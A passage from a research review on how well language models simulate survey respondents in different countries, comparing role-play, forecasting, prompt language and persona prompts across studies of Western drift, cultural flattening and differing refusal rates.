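The table gives the average directional alignment for each model and wording, followed by its share of the baseline gap. The baseline gaps ranged from 0.31 to 0.37.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Role-play | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 (−1%) | 0.007 (2%) | 0.031 (9%) | 0.073 (21%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 (−3%) | 0.018 (6%) | 0.019 (6%) | 0.019 (6%) |
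| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 (3%) | 0.038 (10%) | 0.059 (16%) | 0.075 (20%) |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 (−11%) | −0.007 (−2%) | 0.020 (6%) | 0.034 (11%) |

Changing only the language made three of the four models slightly worse. Role-play helped all four, and forecasting helped three of them more than role-play did. Each instruction was tested in only one wording, so small differences, such as 0.019 versus 0.020, mean little. The consistency across countries is better evidence. Forecasting beat role-play in all 13 country-language pairs for GPT-5.4 and Gemini and in 11 for Qwen, but in only 7 for Claude, which is about what chance would produce.

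The models' answers shifted much more than they improved. Under role-play, Claude's answers moved by 0.192 on average but came 0.019 closer to the real ones. Since the gain on a question can never exceed the shift, about a tenth of the movement was useful. GPT-5.4's forecasts did better, with a gain of 0.073 from a shift of 0.261, but that is less than a third. The rest of the movement overshot the real answers or changed answers that were already close. A developer can therefore tell very little about whether a simulated Kenyan is accurate from the fact that it answers differently from the default model.

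Role-play can also make a model's answers less representative of a country. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) tests prompts for six countries on dimensions such as long-term orientation and indulgence. The prompts moved Llama 3.1's answers farther from the six countries' values overall, and DeepSeek-V3, Claude Opus 4 and Mistral Large adapted poorly.

### What a model knows and what it plays

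For GPT-5.4, the role-play and forecasting prompts used the same question, country and language and differed by one sentence, yet forecasting produced more than twice the gain. The simplest explanation is that the model has information about the country that role-play does not bring out. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that a role-play prompt still produces something like the model's own answer with a hint about the country added, whereas a forecasting prompt is a direct question about other people. If so, a model may know enough about Kenya to forecast Kenyans' answers well and still role-play a Kenyan poorly.

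Part of forecasting's advantage over role-play may come from the scoring. In the invented country above, a forecaster who always answers 1 has a gap of 0.17. A perfect role-player would give the answers of real people drawn at random, so it would sometimes answer 4 or 10, and its average gap would be 0.26. The forecaster's gap is 0.09 smaller, even though the role-player has made no error. That is about twice the difference between forecasting and role-play for GPT-5.4. The scoring probably explains only some of GPT-5.4's difference, because simulated people tend to vary much less than real ones. To find out how much it explains, researchers would have to collect many role-played answers to each question and compare their distribution with the real one.

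One direct comparison found no difference between asking a model to answer as a person and asking it to predict that person's answer. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated European Social Survey respondents from 30 countries on 42 questions, with each prompt describing one real respondent. For Qwen2.5-7B, the within-country correlation between real and simulated answers was 0.027 when it answered as the person and 0.029 when it predicted the answer, both close to zero. A simple regression on five demographic facts reached 0.21. The same test with Llama 3.1-8B was unusable because nearly a quarter of its predictions could not be read as answers.

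Wang's result is compatible with the advantage that Wedgwood and colleagues found, because they measured how close a model comes to a country as a whole, while Wang compared how well it can distinguish one Pole from another. Qwen2.5-7B is also far smaller than the models in the Wedgwood study. But Wang's result does limit how useful forecasting is for simulating individuals, since a model may predict the usual answer in Poland without predicting which Poles give it.

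### Religion moves more than trust

The gains depend heavily on the topic. On questions about religion and science, forecasting gained 0.187 for GPT-5.4 and Qwen and 0.175 for Gemini, well above each model's average over all questions. These questions were also the clearest success for Claude. The next largest gains were on work and economic fairness for GPT-5.4 (0.111) and Gemini (0.130), and on gender and inclusion for Qwen (0.090). The individual questions that improved most were about the importance of God, the choice between freedom and security, and worries about war.

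Forecasts improved least on institutional trust and democracy. Qwen's forecasts on both topics were slightly worse than its default answers. GPT-5.4's errors do not suggest a single cause. On trust, it predicted far higher levels in India than the survey found, missed the unusually high level in China, and placed several low-trust countries too close to the middle. It also overestimated how optimistic Argentines and Colombians are about science and technology. On gender, it overestimated how egalitarian Argentina and Canada are and underestimated how egalitarian Great Britain is.

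Wang's results on trust seem to show the opposite. When Qwen2.5-7B simulated Europeans, its answers on trust in the police, parliament and the legal system ranked the countries well, with correlations near 0.8. But a correlation can be high when the order is right even if every country's level is wrong, and the model's averages across all questions combined were too high in all 30 countries. Ranking Finns above Bulgarians on trust in parliament may also be easier than placing India and China on the same scale.

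Wang suggests that models reproduce what people publicly say about a country more than what its residents report about themselves. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) fits this. The study asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict how people in 90 societies rate 150 scenarios, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various situations, and compared the predictions with ratings from more than 25,000 people. For the average scenario, the correlation between predicted and real differences between societies was between 0.23 and 0.33. The models did best on kissing and flirting, which people often consider vulgar and presumably write about more, and poorly on talking and reading a newspaper. Forecasting therefore works where the differences are conspicuous, but it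 doesn't give access to a general knowledge of other countries.

### Gains by country

GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen all improved most when forecasting Jordan. Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia were also near the top. Great Britain, Canada and the United States were at the bottom for every model. GPT-5.4 improved by only 0.010, 0.018 and 0.025 on these three, and Qwen got worse on all of them.

A Western default would produce this pattern. If a model's default answers are already close to British ones, naming Britain can improve them only a little and can easily make them overshoot, as happened when Tao and colleagues named Finland and Switzerland. Naming Jordan improves the answers much more, but they may still be inaccurate because they start much farther away. Models also struggle to distinguish similar countries outside the West. None of the four models that Eriksson and colleagues tested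 reproduced the real differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic.

Models built for a particular language did not do better than general models in these tests. On the three Arabic-speaking countries, forecasts by Jais-2-8B-Chat, an Arabic model, were slightly worse than its default answers (−0.022), while the four general models gained between 0.036 and 0.121. Airavata, a Hindi model, gained 0.031 on India, about the same as Claude but less than GPT-5.4 (0.093). YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, a Russian model, was the exception under role-play, gaining 0.020 on Russia compared with GPT-5.4's 0.012, but it gained less when forecasting (0.010 compared with 0.081). Jais and YandexGPT have only 8 billion parameters each, so these results are stronger evidence about small local models than about local models in general.

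A simulation of a country should also predict its answers better than simpler methods do. In the European data, Wang predicted each country's answers by averaging those of its neighbors, without a language model. This ranked the countries about as well as a model prompted with only the country's name (a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.52). Its median error in the level of the answers was 5.6 percent of the scale, against 18 percent for the model given a full description of each respondent. Averaging requires real answers from neighboring countries, which are more often available in Europe than elsewhere.

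### Unequal refusals

The models did not all answer the same questions. GPT-5.4 gave a usable answer to 96.7 percent of the forecasting prompts, Qwen to 96.3 percent and Claude to 92.7 percent, but Gemini to only 79.0 percent. Gemini refused most often in Arabic, and to a lesser extent in Russian and Hindi. It answered more of the role-play prompts (86.1 percent) than the forecasting prompts, so its scores on the two tasks are based on different sets of questions.

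Gemini's refusals are enough to change the ranking. If every unanswered question counts as a gain of zero, Gemini's forecasting score falls from 0.075 to 0.059, while GPT-5.4's falls only from 0.073 to 0.071, which puts GPT-5.4 ahead. Gemini's advantage from forecasting over role-play shrinks from 0.016 to about 0.008. Zero is an arbitrary choice and may understate Gemini's gain, because the answers it did give improved most in Arabic, where it also refused most. GPT-5.4's result is more reliable evidence for forecasting over role-play because it refused few questions, and nearly the same number under both prompts.

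When such a model simulates Moroccans, it leaves some questions unanswered that real Moroccans would have answered. If those questions concern sensitive subjects, the simulated sample will have the fewest answers where Morocco differs most from the West.

### Four Asian communities

The WVS records how people answer a questionnaire, but a simulated user often has to respond to a concrete situation. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents Re3Culture, a dataset with both kinds of evidence from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in two standard questionnaires, one on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values and one on Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions. They also answered open questions about topics such as family duties and work, and ranked the values behind each response.

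Yao and colleagues gave models the same tasks under three instructions:

- direct: use your default judgment, without adopting any culture or persona
- cultural role-play: answer from the values widely shared in, say, contemporary Korean culture
- demographic role-play: give the personal view of one Korean with a stated demographic profile

On the Schwartz questionnaire, both kinds of role-play brought the models closer to the real communities than the direct instruction did. On the Hofstede questionnaire, they helped the large commercial models, but neither kind helped consistently on the open questions. A prompt that improves survey answers can therefore fail to bring a simulated Korean user's advice about an elderly parent any closer to the advice real Koreans would give.

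Even with role-play, the models were still farther from each community than random groups of its own participants were. That comparison somewhat favors the humans, because each random group was also part of the full sample it was compared with. Some of the improvement with role-play may come from the change of language, because for the questionnaires, Yao and colleagues analyzed the direct answers in English and the role-played ones in the local language, except for Singapore.

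Each participant had answered once with their own values and once with what they believed their community expected. In nearly all the communities, the simulated answers were closer to these perceived expectations than to the personal values. This is unsurprising for the cultural role-play prompt, which calls for widely shared values, but the demographic prompt calls for a personal view. Yao and colleagues conclude that models reproduce a culture's public image more readily than the range of its members' own priorities. This could also explain why the simulated Russians of 2023 condemned sex between unmarried adults far more often than real Russians did. Such errors can make a country look less Western than it is.

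Re3Culture has no American or European participants, so it can't show whether simulated Koreans drift toward the West.

### Which way the remaining error points

The best evidence on direction comes from Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*. They asked four newer models what share of adults in each of 40 countries would choose each option on the ten questions of the Inglehart-Welzel map. This is closer to forecasting than to role-play. They recorded whether each simulated country landed too far toward self-expression or toward secular values. In their map's own units, an average country lies 0.40 from the center. A minus sign in the last column means the simulated countries were too traditional.

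| Model | Distance, no country named | Distance, country named | Error toward self-expression | Error toward secular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.043 | −0.049 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.085 | −0.046 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.000 | −0.047 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.118 | 0.067 |

Naming the country removed 61 to 71 percent of the distance, far more than the 6 to 21 percent that Wedgwood and colleagues found for forecasting. Newer models may explain some of the difference, but the measurements also differ. Daryani and colleagues compared averages with averages, which makes a distance of zero possible, and several of the map's questions are about religion and sexual morality, where country prompts work best.

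Most Western countries lie toward the self-expression and secular ends of the map. Only Qwen3.6-Plus erred in both directions. Claude and GPT-5.5 placed countries too far toward self-expression but also too far toward tradition, and Gemini showed no lean toward self-expression. These results partly support Western drift, on the self-expression axis and in three of the four models. The 40 countries include Germany, the United States and several other Western countries, so the averages do not describe non-Western countries alone. The lean shared across countries is also smaller than the typical error. GPT-5.5 misplaced countries by 0.19 on average, while its average errors on the two axes combine to only about 0.10. Much of the remaining error varies by country, and four of the five least accurate placements were in East and Southeast Asia.

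Outdated information might explain why three of the four models placed countries too far toward traditional values. When the prompt gave no year, the models' placements matched surveys from 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one, and nearly all of these countries had been moving toward secular and self-expression values. But outdated information would also lead models to place countries too low on self-expression, and none of the four did that on average. The lean toward self-expression needs another explanation, plausibly a remnant of the models' default answers.

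Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) report a more uniform result in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*. When they asked Gemma-4-31B to answer as a typical human, its answers placed it among the Catholic European countries on the map. When they named a country, its answers moved toward that country but consistently stopped short. The shortfall could reflect Western drift, but flattening could also produce it, because nine of the ten countries in the study, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Sweden, are at the outer edge of the map.

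The evidence from China is clearer. On the WVS questions about what is justifiable, Haslett and colleagues estimate that giving a model the same nationality as the participants raised its similarity to them by 0.038, far too little to close the gap of about 0.30 in favor of Americans. Their prompt only stated a nationality and then asked what "you" think. This kind of prompt may bring out the least of what a model knows.

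It also matters whether simulated answers are compared with real Westerners' answers or with the model's predictions of them. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, the models' ratings of everyday behavior were closest or second closest to their own predictions for the United States. They were not especially close to Americans' actual ratings, which ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 societies. If simulated Kenyans' answers drift toward a model's predictions for Americans, a researcher who compares them with real Americans' answers may miss the drift.

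A model that misreads a response scale can also appear to drift toward Western values. Wang found that small models often read an unlabeled numeric scale backwards when a low number meant strong agreement. On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, Qwen2.5-7B ranked the European countries almost in reverse (a correlation of −0.82), so the least accepting countries appeared the most accepting. Anyone who looked only at the least accepting countries would have mistaken this for a strong Western drift. Labeling both ends of the scale in words largely removed such reversals, so it is a sensible check before attributing an error to a model's values.

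Tests that measure only the size of the error can give different results. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares human answers to a moral questionnaire with those of six models given personas from 14 countries. The average error was 1.57 for the five European countries and 1.42 for the five African ones, so the models simulated Europeans no better than Africans. Japan had the largest error, at 2.97, slightly more than twice the average for Nigeria and Egypt. These figures count against the idea that models simulate Western people well and everyone else badly, though they do not show whether the simulated Nigerians were too Western.

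## Asking in English or in the respondent's language

Asking a survey question in the respondent's language instead of English often brings a model's answers slightly closer to those of real respondents, but it rarely removes their tilt toward American answers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found that changing the language improved the match in more than 82 percent of tests, while Wedgwood and colleagues found that it slightly worsened the match for three of four models. Much of this conflict comes from how the researchers collected and scored the answers.

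### What a language could carry

A model learns Korean mostly from text that Korean speakers wrote, so a question in Korean may lead it toward opinions that are common in Korea. An English question about Koreans draws more on what English speakers have written about them. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) was an early paper showing that the same model can express different values in Chinese and in English. Switching to the respondent's language may change the answers without improving them.

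The argument that the prompt's language has no effect starts from the large share of English in the training text. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) lists languages by their share of websites, with English at 49.7 percent and Hindi at 0.04 percent. It also quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-4, according to which most of the model's training data was in English, including the data used to align it. A model trained this way could learn its values from English text and then express them in whatever language the user writes.

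English may be the better language for questions about some countries. On *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of cultural sensitivity, models scored about 47.5 percent on average in both English and local languages. They did slightly better in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, and slightly better in English for Turkey, South Korea, India and Japan. One possible reason is that much detailed commentary on non-European societies, such as travel writing, is in English. But this is weak evidence, because it covers only seven countries and the gaps were 1 to 6 percent. On *CulturALL* (2026), which sets practical tasks in particular cultures, accuracy was by contrast about 8 percent lower on English translations than on the original questions. Both tests concern cultural knowledge, and a model can know a country's customs without answering a value survey as its people would.

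The parts of a prompt can be in different languages. A researcher can describe an Egyptian in English, ask the question in Arabic and request the answer as a number rather than in words. Liu and colleagues translated the instructions, examples and question together, so their results can't show which translation mattered.

### Eight models in eight languages

Liu and colleagues selected 144 opinion questions from the WVS and tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten countries where the WVS had interviewed everyone in one language: Argentina, Chile and Uruguay for Spanish, and one country each for Chinese, Japanese, Korean, German, Russian, Vietnamese and Portuguese. This excluded places like Singapore, where respondents could see the questionnaire in more than one language. They used the survey's own translations so that the models received the same wording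 as the people they were compared with.

Each model wrote a percentage for every answer option, such as 31 percent for option 1 and 4 percent for option 2. The score is 1 minus the normalized Wasserstein distance between this distribution and the real one, averaged over the questions, so 1 is a perfect match. The table gives the average score over the eight models for the two countries that the paper reports in full.

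| Instruction | China, in English | China, in Chinese | Germany, in English | Germany, in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Role-play as a member of the country | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Role-play plus five real answer distributions | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

Changing the language helped in every row of the table. On its own, it helped about as much as naming the country in English (0.837 against 0.836 for China, and 0.861 each for Germany). For China, five examples of real answers helped more than the language alone. These results support the claim that language adds something to existing methods, which is narrower than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that it steers models more effectively than those methods.

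The gains are also small. Asking in Chinese reduced the models' distance from China by about 13 percent, and asking in Chinese with role-play reduced it by 25 percent. The 82 percent figure is the share of comparisons in which the score rose at all, even slightly. China and Germany are also favorable cases. The score rose in 45 of their 48 comparisons, compared with about four in five for the other eight countries.

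Germany gained nearly as much as China, so the improvement isn't specifically a correction of Western drift. Part of it may come from the official wording, which fits the German data better than an English version does.

For GPT-5, the newest of the eight models, the language hardly mattered once the prompt named the country. Role-playing a Chinese person in English raised its score from 0.835 to 0.895, and switching to Chinese added only 0.003. For Germany, switching to German added 0.0001. For GPT-4, switching the Chinese role-play from English to Chinese added 0.047. GPT-5's results are closer than GPT-4's to the findings of *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), a study of ten models by Bulté and Rigouts Terryn. It found that naming the culture helped more than changing the language, and that doing both was no better than naming the culture in English.

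### Why other tests find less

Wedgwood and colleagues changed only the language and measured effects between −0.034 and 0.012. These are on nearly the same scale as the gains of 0.024 for China and 0.020 for Germany in the other study. The two studies therefore disagree by about 3 percent of the length of a response scale, far less than their conclusions suggest.

The answer format could account for a difference of that size. Wedgwood and colleagues collected one answer per question. If a model leans 90 to 10 toward "agree" in English and 80 to 20 in Arabic, its single answer is "agree" both times, and the shift doesn't show. If it leans 55 to 45 in English and 45 to 55 in Arabic, a shift of the same size reverses the answer. A stated distribution would move by 10 percentage points in both cases. Durmus and colleagues, who found no movement toward the speakers' countries, used a third method,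 the probabilities of the answer letters. To find out how much the format matters, researchers would have to ask the same models the same questions in all three formats.

The choice of languages probably matters too. All eight languages in the Liu study are well represented online by the measure Kazemi and colleagues use. Wedgwood and colleagues included Hindi, which is not well represented by that measure, and three Arabic-speaking countries. Asking a question in Arabic does not identify which of those countries it concerns.

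Haslett and colleagues found that, on the WVS items, matching the language of the questionnaire to the participants raised a model's similarity to them by 0.042, about as much as matching the nationality did. The gap in favor of Americans was much larger, and changing the language did not remove it, since it was measured by comparing Chinese participants with answers given in Chinese.

### Chinese, with and without a China prompt

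Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, varied the language and the country separately. They gave four GPT models and two DeepSeek models Hofstede's 24-question Values Survey Module in English and in simplified Chinese, with a prompt that named China, the United States or neither. Each combination produced 20 completed surveys. The answers yield six scores, for dimensions such as individualism and long-term orientation, and the distance to a country is the sum of the six gaps between the model's scores and the country's. Luther and Brown call a total of 90 or less a strong match. These are the averages per model, calculated from their totals:

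| Prompt | Distance to the United States | Distance to China |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 109.1 | 225.0 |
| Chinese, no country | 144.6 | 190.9 |
| English, naming the country measured | 113.7 | 158.0 |
| Chinese, naming the country measured | 142.5 | 176.5 |

Asking in Chinese without naming a country moved the models toward China and away from the United States, but they remained closer to the United States. Naming China in an English prompt reduced the distance to China by 29.8 percent, compared with 15.2 percent for switching to Chinese. It also reduced the distance more than naming China in a Chinese prompt did. Results varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 matched China closely when asked in Chinese with no country named (89.25), whereas both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States under all six prompts.

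These distances have a weakness that comes from the questionnaire itself. The formula for individualism, for example, is

individualism = 35 × (m04 − m01) + 35 × (m09 − m06) + C

where m04 is the average answer to question 4, and so on. The researcher chooses the constant C, and nobody has published the constants behind the official country scores. Luther and Brown set theirs so that the possible scores centered on 50. Suppose a model scores 60 in English and 50 in Chinese, and China's score is 40. Chinese seems to halve the distance. With a constant 20 points lower, the model scores 40 and 30, and Chinese turns a perfect match into a gap of 10. So the study shows that the language changed the models' answers, but its evidence that they came closer to China's is weaker.

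### A Saudi persona in two languages

Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, avoid this problem by comparing one simulated country with another, which cancels the constants. They tested JEV, a TypeSafe AI model that returns a probability for each answer option and never writes text. JEV answered the same 24 questions in the role of 12 Saudi and 12 American personas, matched on age and gender, and also with no persona. They then measured how far the difference between the Saudi and American personas' answers went in the direction of the difference between Hofstede's published scores for the two countries. A share of 100 percent means that the simulated difference went exactly as far in that direction as the published one.

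With the main prompt, the share was 87 percent in English and 62 percent in Arabic. Prompting in Arabic therefore made the simulated Saudis answer more like the simulated Americans. For example, in English the Saudi personas agreed more strongly than the American ones that employees should never break an organization's rules, but in Arabic the two groups answered almost alike.

A second set of prompts separated the language of the persona from the language of the question:

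| Language of the instructions and persona | Questions in English | Questions in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| English | 103.5% | 71.6% |
| Arabic | 97.2% | 70.2% |

On average, Arabic questions lowered the share by 29.5 points and Arabic personas lowered it by 3.9, a drop too small to distinguish from no effect. A developer who translates only the description of a Saudi user can therefore expect little change from this model. The language of the reply can't have caused these results, because JEV does not write a reply. The cause could be Arabic in general or the particular translation of the 24 questions, since Asseri and Asseri used only one translation.

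Although the share was larger in English, English was not more accurate overall. The simulated difference also departed from the published one in other ways, mainly because the simulated Saudis were less oriented to the long term than the simulated Americans, while the published scores put Saudis slightly ahead. Counting every departure, the total error was about 60 percent of the size of the published difference in both languages. Hofstede's scores for the two countries come from different periods and samples, so they are only a rough standard.

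Asking in Arabic did not make JEV answer like a Saudi when the prompt described no persona. On a scale from its American personas' answers (0) to its Saudi personas' answers (1), its answers were at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic. Of the eight ways of asking, only a third-person question in Arabic put its answers near the middle, at 0.53.

When a model writes out its answer, the language of the reply may also affect what it says. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three models for advice on personal dilemmas, stating the user's country either in English or in the country's own language. Two other models then rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Using the country's own language made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.14 points more individualist, but had no clear effect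 on GPT-5.4's. Shifts this small could also come from the rating models, if they interpret Hindi advice, for example, differently from English advice.

### Different languages, different countries

A model that answers differently in German and Turkish may seem to distinguish Germans from Turks when it is only reacting to the language. To test for this, Eriksson and colleagues asked four models to predict how people in Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey rate everyday behavior. They asked about each country in all four countries' languages and in English.

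With English prompts, Claude Opus 4.6's predictions for the four countries varied 0.41 times as much as the real ratings. With prompts in each country's language, they varied 0.80 times as much, but the added variation mostly didn't match the real differences between the countries. The predictions were therefore hardly better at showing which countries rated a behavior higher. On a measure where 1 means that a model recovers the real differences in full, Claude went from 0.40 to 0.41. GPT-5.4 improved from 0.21 to 0.36, though with only four countries that gain could be chance, and GPT-5 got slightly worse.

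The prompt language can produce differences between simulated populations by changing how a model uses the rating scale. If a model gives higher ratings to everything in German, its simulated Germans will differ from simulated Brazilians prompted in Portuguese, and the difference would look cultural even if the model had learned nothing about either country.

Results were somewhat better across a wider set of 16 countries, each tested in its own language. The average correlation between predicted and real differences rose by 0.04 to 0.12, depending on the model, and the average error fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points on a scale 5 points long.

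Language is even less useful for telling apart countries that share one. The four models almost completely failed to distinguish Algeria from Saudi Arabia, which used the same Arabic questionnaire. On the scale where 1 is full recovery, they scored between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic. Similarly, a Spanish question that doesn't name a country gets the same answer whether the developer wants to simulate Argentines, Chileans or Uruguayans. For English-speaking countries, developers often have no other language to switch to. Jeripity Venkata could not separate language from country for Nigeria, because English is both its official language and the language of the study. The Nigerian users in that study received the advice that was furthest from their country's survey answers.

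### Online text and accuracy

In 2024, Kazemi and colleagues tested whether models simulate people better when more online text exists in those people's language. For each of 21 country-language pairs, they put 94 WVS questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo in that language and told the models to answer as a citizen of that country. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the real average by at least half of that average.

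GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the least online text as for those with the most. The logarithm of a language's share of websites accounted for 44 percent of the variance in error rates for GPT-4o and 72 percent for GPT-4-turbo. The relationship was weaker without English, Spanish and Portuguese, which are spoken in many countries.

This is a correlation across 21 pairs for two models that are now old, and the pairs differ in more than the amount of online text. Countries whose languages have few websites also tend to be poorer and further from the West in their values, so a model with a Western default would make larger errors there even if the amount of text had no effect. Kazemi and colleagues also suggest that Hindi and Swahili did better than their online presence predicts because English is common in India and Kenya. If so, a model can learn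 about a country from text in another language.

The definition of an error may exaggerate the pattern. On a 10-point item, an answer has to be 4 points off to count as an error if the real average is 8, but only 1 point off if the average is 2. On questions about whether acts such as divorce or abortion are justifiable, 1 means "never", so the strictest countries have the lowest averages and the smallest margin. Ethical values were one of the three topics where languages with little online text had clearly higher error rates.

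Native speakers who checked the questionnaires found that some translations change the meaning of a question. The English item is about whether children suffer when a mother works for pay, but the Vietnamese version is about whether they suffer when she spends too much time working. In Hausa, the word used for crime means terrorism. A model that answers differently in Vietnamese may therefore be correctly interpreting a different question. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing model answers with those of people who read the same version.

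### Models built for India

If the problem were only a shortage of local text, further training on such text should reduce it. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, tested this with six models that developers had trained or adapted for Indian languages and six general ones. They used 94 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which Indians and Americans clearly disagree, and measured which country each model resembled more:

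tilt = (similarity to India − similarity to the United States) / (1 − similarity between the two countries)

A tilt of 1 is fully Indian and −1 fully American. None of the Indian models had a statistically significant tilt toward India when asked in English with no country named. Sarvam-M, which had come closest to India on the Inglehart-Welzel map, scored about −0.22 and was more American than Mistral 3.1, the general model its developers built it from. On whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, 30 percent of Indians say "very good" and 17 percent "very bad", while 63 percent of Americans say "very bad". Sarvam-M put 98 percent on "very bad".

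Asking in Hindi helped only a little. Translating the question but leaving the instructions in English moved the Indian models' tilt by 0.04 on average, and translating both moved it by 0.06. Only two of the models then leaned significantly toward India, with tilts of 0.07 and 0.04. On the map, translating the question brought the Indian models 18 percent closer to India on average, but it did so by moving them toward the United States, which lay in roughly the same direction from their starting positions.

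When the questions were in English and no country was named, every Indian model was farther from India on the map than the United States was. This shows how badly the models represented India, but not that they leaned American, since a model can be far from both countries. The tilt scores are better evidence of an American lean, as is the fact that Sarvam-M was closer to the United States than to India under every prompt tested on the map.

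The extra training did not reliably add knowledge of India either. On 46 questions about Indian customs, Gajendra, a Hindi model built on Llama 2, got 45 percent right, compared with 57 percent for Llama 2 itself. Sarvam-M got 79 percent, compared with 81 percent for Mistral 3.1. Only Aryabhatta improved on the model it was built on, from 50 to 53 percent. The researchers blame a shortage of text that reflects Indian life, especially in the first stage of training. Translated English text would not fix this, because a model can learn Hindi from it without learning what Hindi speakers think. All six models are small, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, and a larger model trained from the start on text by Indian writers might do better.

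## When simulated countries become too alike or too different

Even when a simulated country isn't too Western, it can differ too much or too little from other simulated countries. In tests of four models, Chae and colleagues found that simulated populations differed from one another far more than real ones do when only the country was named, and far less when personas had more than two dozen attributes. The detailed personas usually scored best on ordinary accuracy, so a developer who chose a method by accuracy alone would often have picked the one that erased most of the differences between countries.

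### Dividing simulated differences by real ones

Chae and colleagues call their measure Cultural Divergence Preservation (CDP). It has four steps:

1. For each survey question, average the answer distributions of all the countries, counting every country equally.
2. Measure the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each country's distribution and this average.
3. Average the results over all countries and questions.
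4. Do the same with real people's answers, and divide the simulated figure by the real one.

A CDP below 100 percent means flattening, and one above 100 percent means exaggeration.

Suppose researchers ask people in three invented countries whether most people can be trusted. In the first country 30 percent say yes, in the second 50 percent, and in the third, the Western one, 70 percent. The average is 50 percent. The first and third countries each have a divergence of 0.030 from it and the second has none, so the real figure, the average of the three divergences, is 0.020. The table shows what five simulations of these countries would score. The error is the average divergence between each simulated country and its real counterpart.

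| Simulated shares saying yes | What went wrong | CDP | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 50%, 60% | Differences halved | 24% | 0.005 |
| 10%, 50%, 90% | Differences doubled | 484% | 0.031 |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | Every country gives the average answer | 0% | 0.020 |
| 70%, 70%, 70% | Every country answers like the Western one | 0% | 0.050 |
| 70%, 50%, 30% | First and third countries swapped | 100% | 0.079 |

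Divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap between countries, so halving the differences gives a CDP of 24 percent rather than 50. A CDP of 400 percent therefore means that the simulated countries are about twice as far apart as they should be.

The last three rows show why CDP can't detect Western drift. It is 0 percent whether the countries have all moved to the middle or all moved to the Western answer, and a perfect 100 percent when two countries have swapped places. Chae and colleagues themselves point out the problem with swapped countries, warn against using CDP as a general quality score, and suggest also checking the order of the countries.

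### A country name, a short persona and a long one

Chae and colleagues used six WVS questions, on respect for authority, happiness, trust, abortion, petitions and national pride. The countries were Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States. For each country they generated 300 respondents in each of three ways:

- Country name only: the model is an average person who was born in the country and lives there.
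- Short persona: a one-line description from a large public collection, assigned to the country and expanded by a model into a character with a name, age, appearance, experience and personality.
- Detailed persona: a form filled in with attributes such as education, income, religion, core values, political leaning and hobbies.

The table gives the CDP for the WVS questions, with the error (the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the real country) in brackets.

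| Model | Country name only | Short persona | Detailed persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 289% (0.402) | 99% (0.331) | 16% (0.339) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 461% (0.297) | 68% (0.181) | 28% (0.133) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 439% (0.247) | 61% (0.123) | 27% (0.085) |
| Llama-2-13B | 184% (0.251) | 44% (0.189) | 14% (0.224) |

They repeated the test with a 50-item personality questionnaire for Argentina, Australia and India. The country name alone gave 265 to 501 percent, short personas gave 48 to 81 percent, and detailed personas gave 31 to 59 percent. Across both surveys, detailed personas had the lowest error in six of eight tests and the strongest flattening in all eight. This pattern held when they regenerated the respondents with other random seeds.

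A model can have a good CDP and still give inaccurate answers. With short personas, Gemma's simulated countries differed from one another almost exactly as much as real countries do, at 99 percent of the human level, but their error of 0.331 was among the largest in the table.

The exaggeration also affected the United States. With only the country name in the prompt, simulated Americans were 2.7 to 3.7 times as far from the six-country average as real Americans were, depending on the model. Drift by the other five countries toward American answers can't explain this alone, because it would have put the simulated United States closer to the average than the real one. Some drift may still have occurred alongside the exaggeration.

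### How the flattest simulation can be the most accurate

Chae and colleagues tested how much accuracy a simulation loses by flattening differences between countries. They started from the real answers and moved every country toward the average. Moving every country 20 percent of the way removed 38 percent of the divergence between countries and produced an error of only 0.001. Moving them all the way, so that Kenyans and Germans answered identically, produced an error of 0.022. The median error of the actual simulations was 0.235, more than ten times as large.

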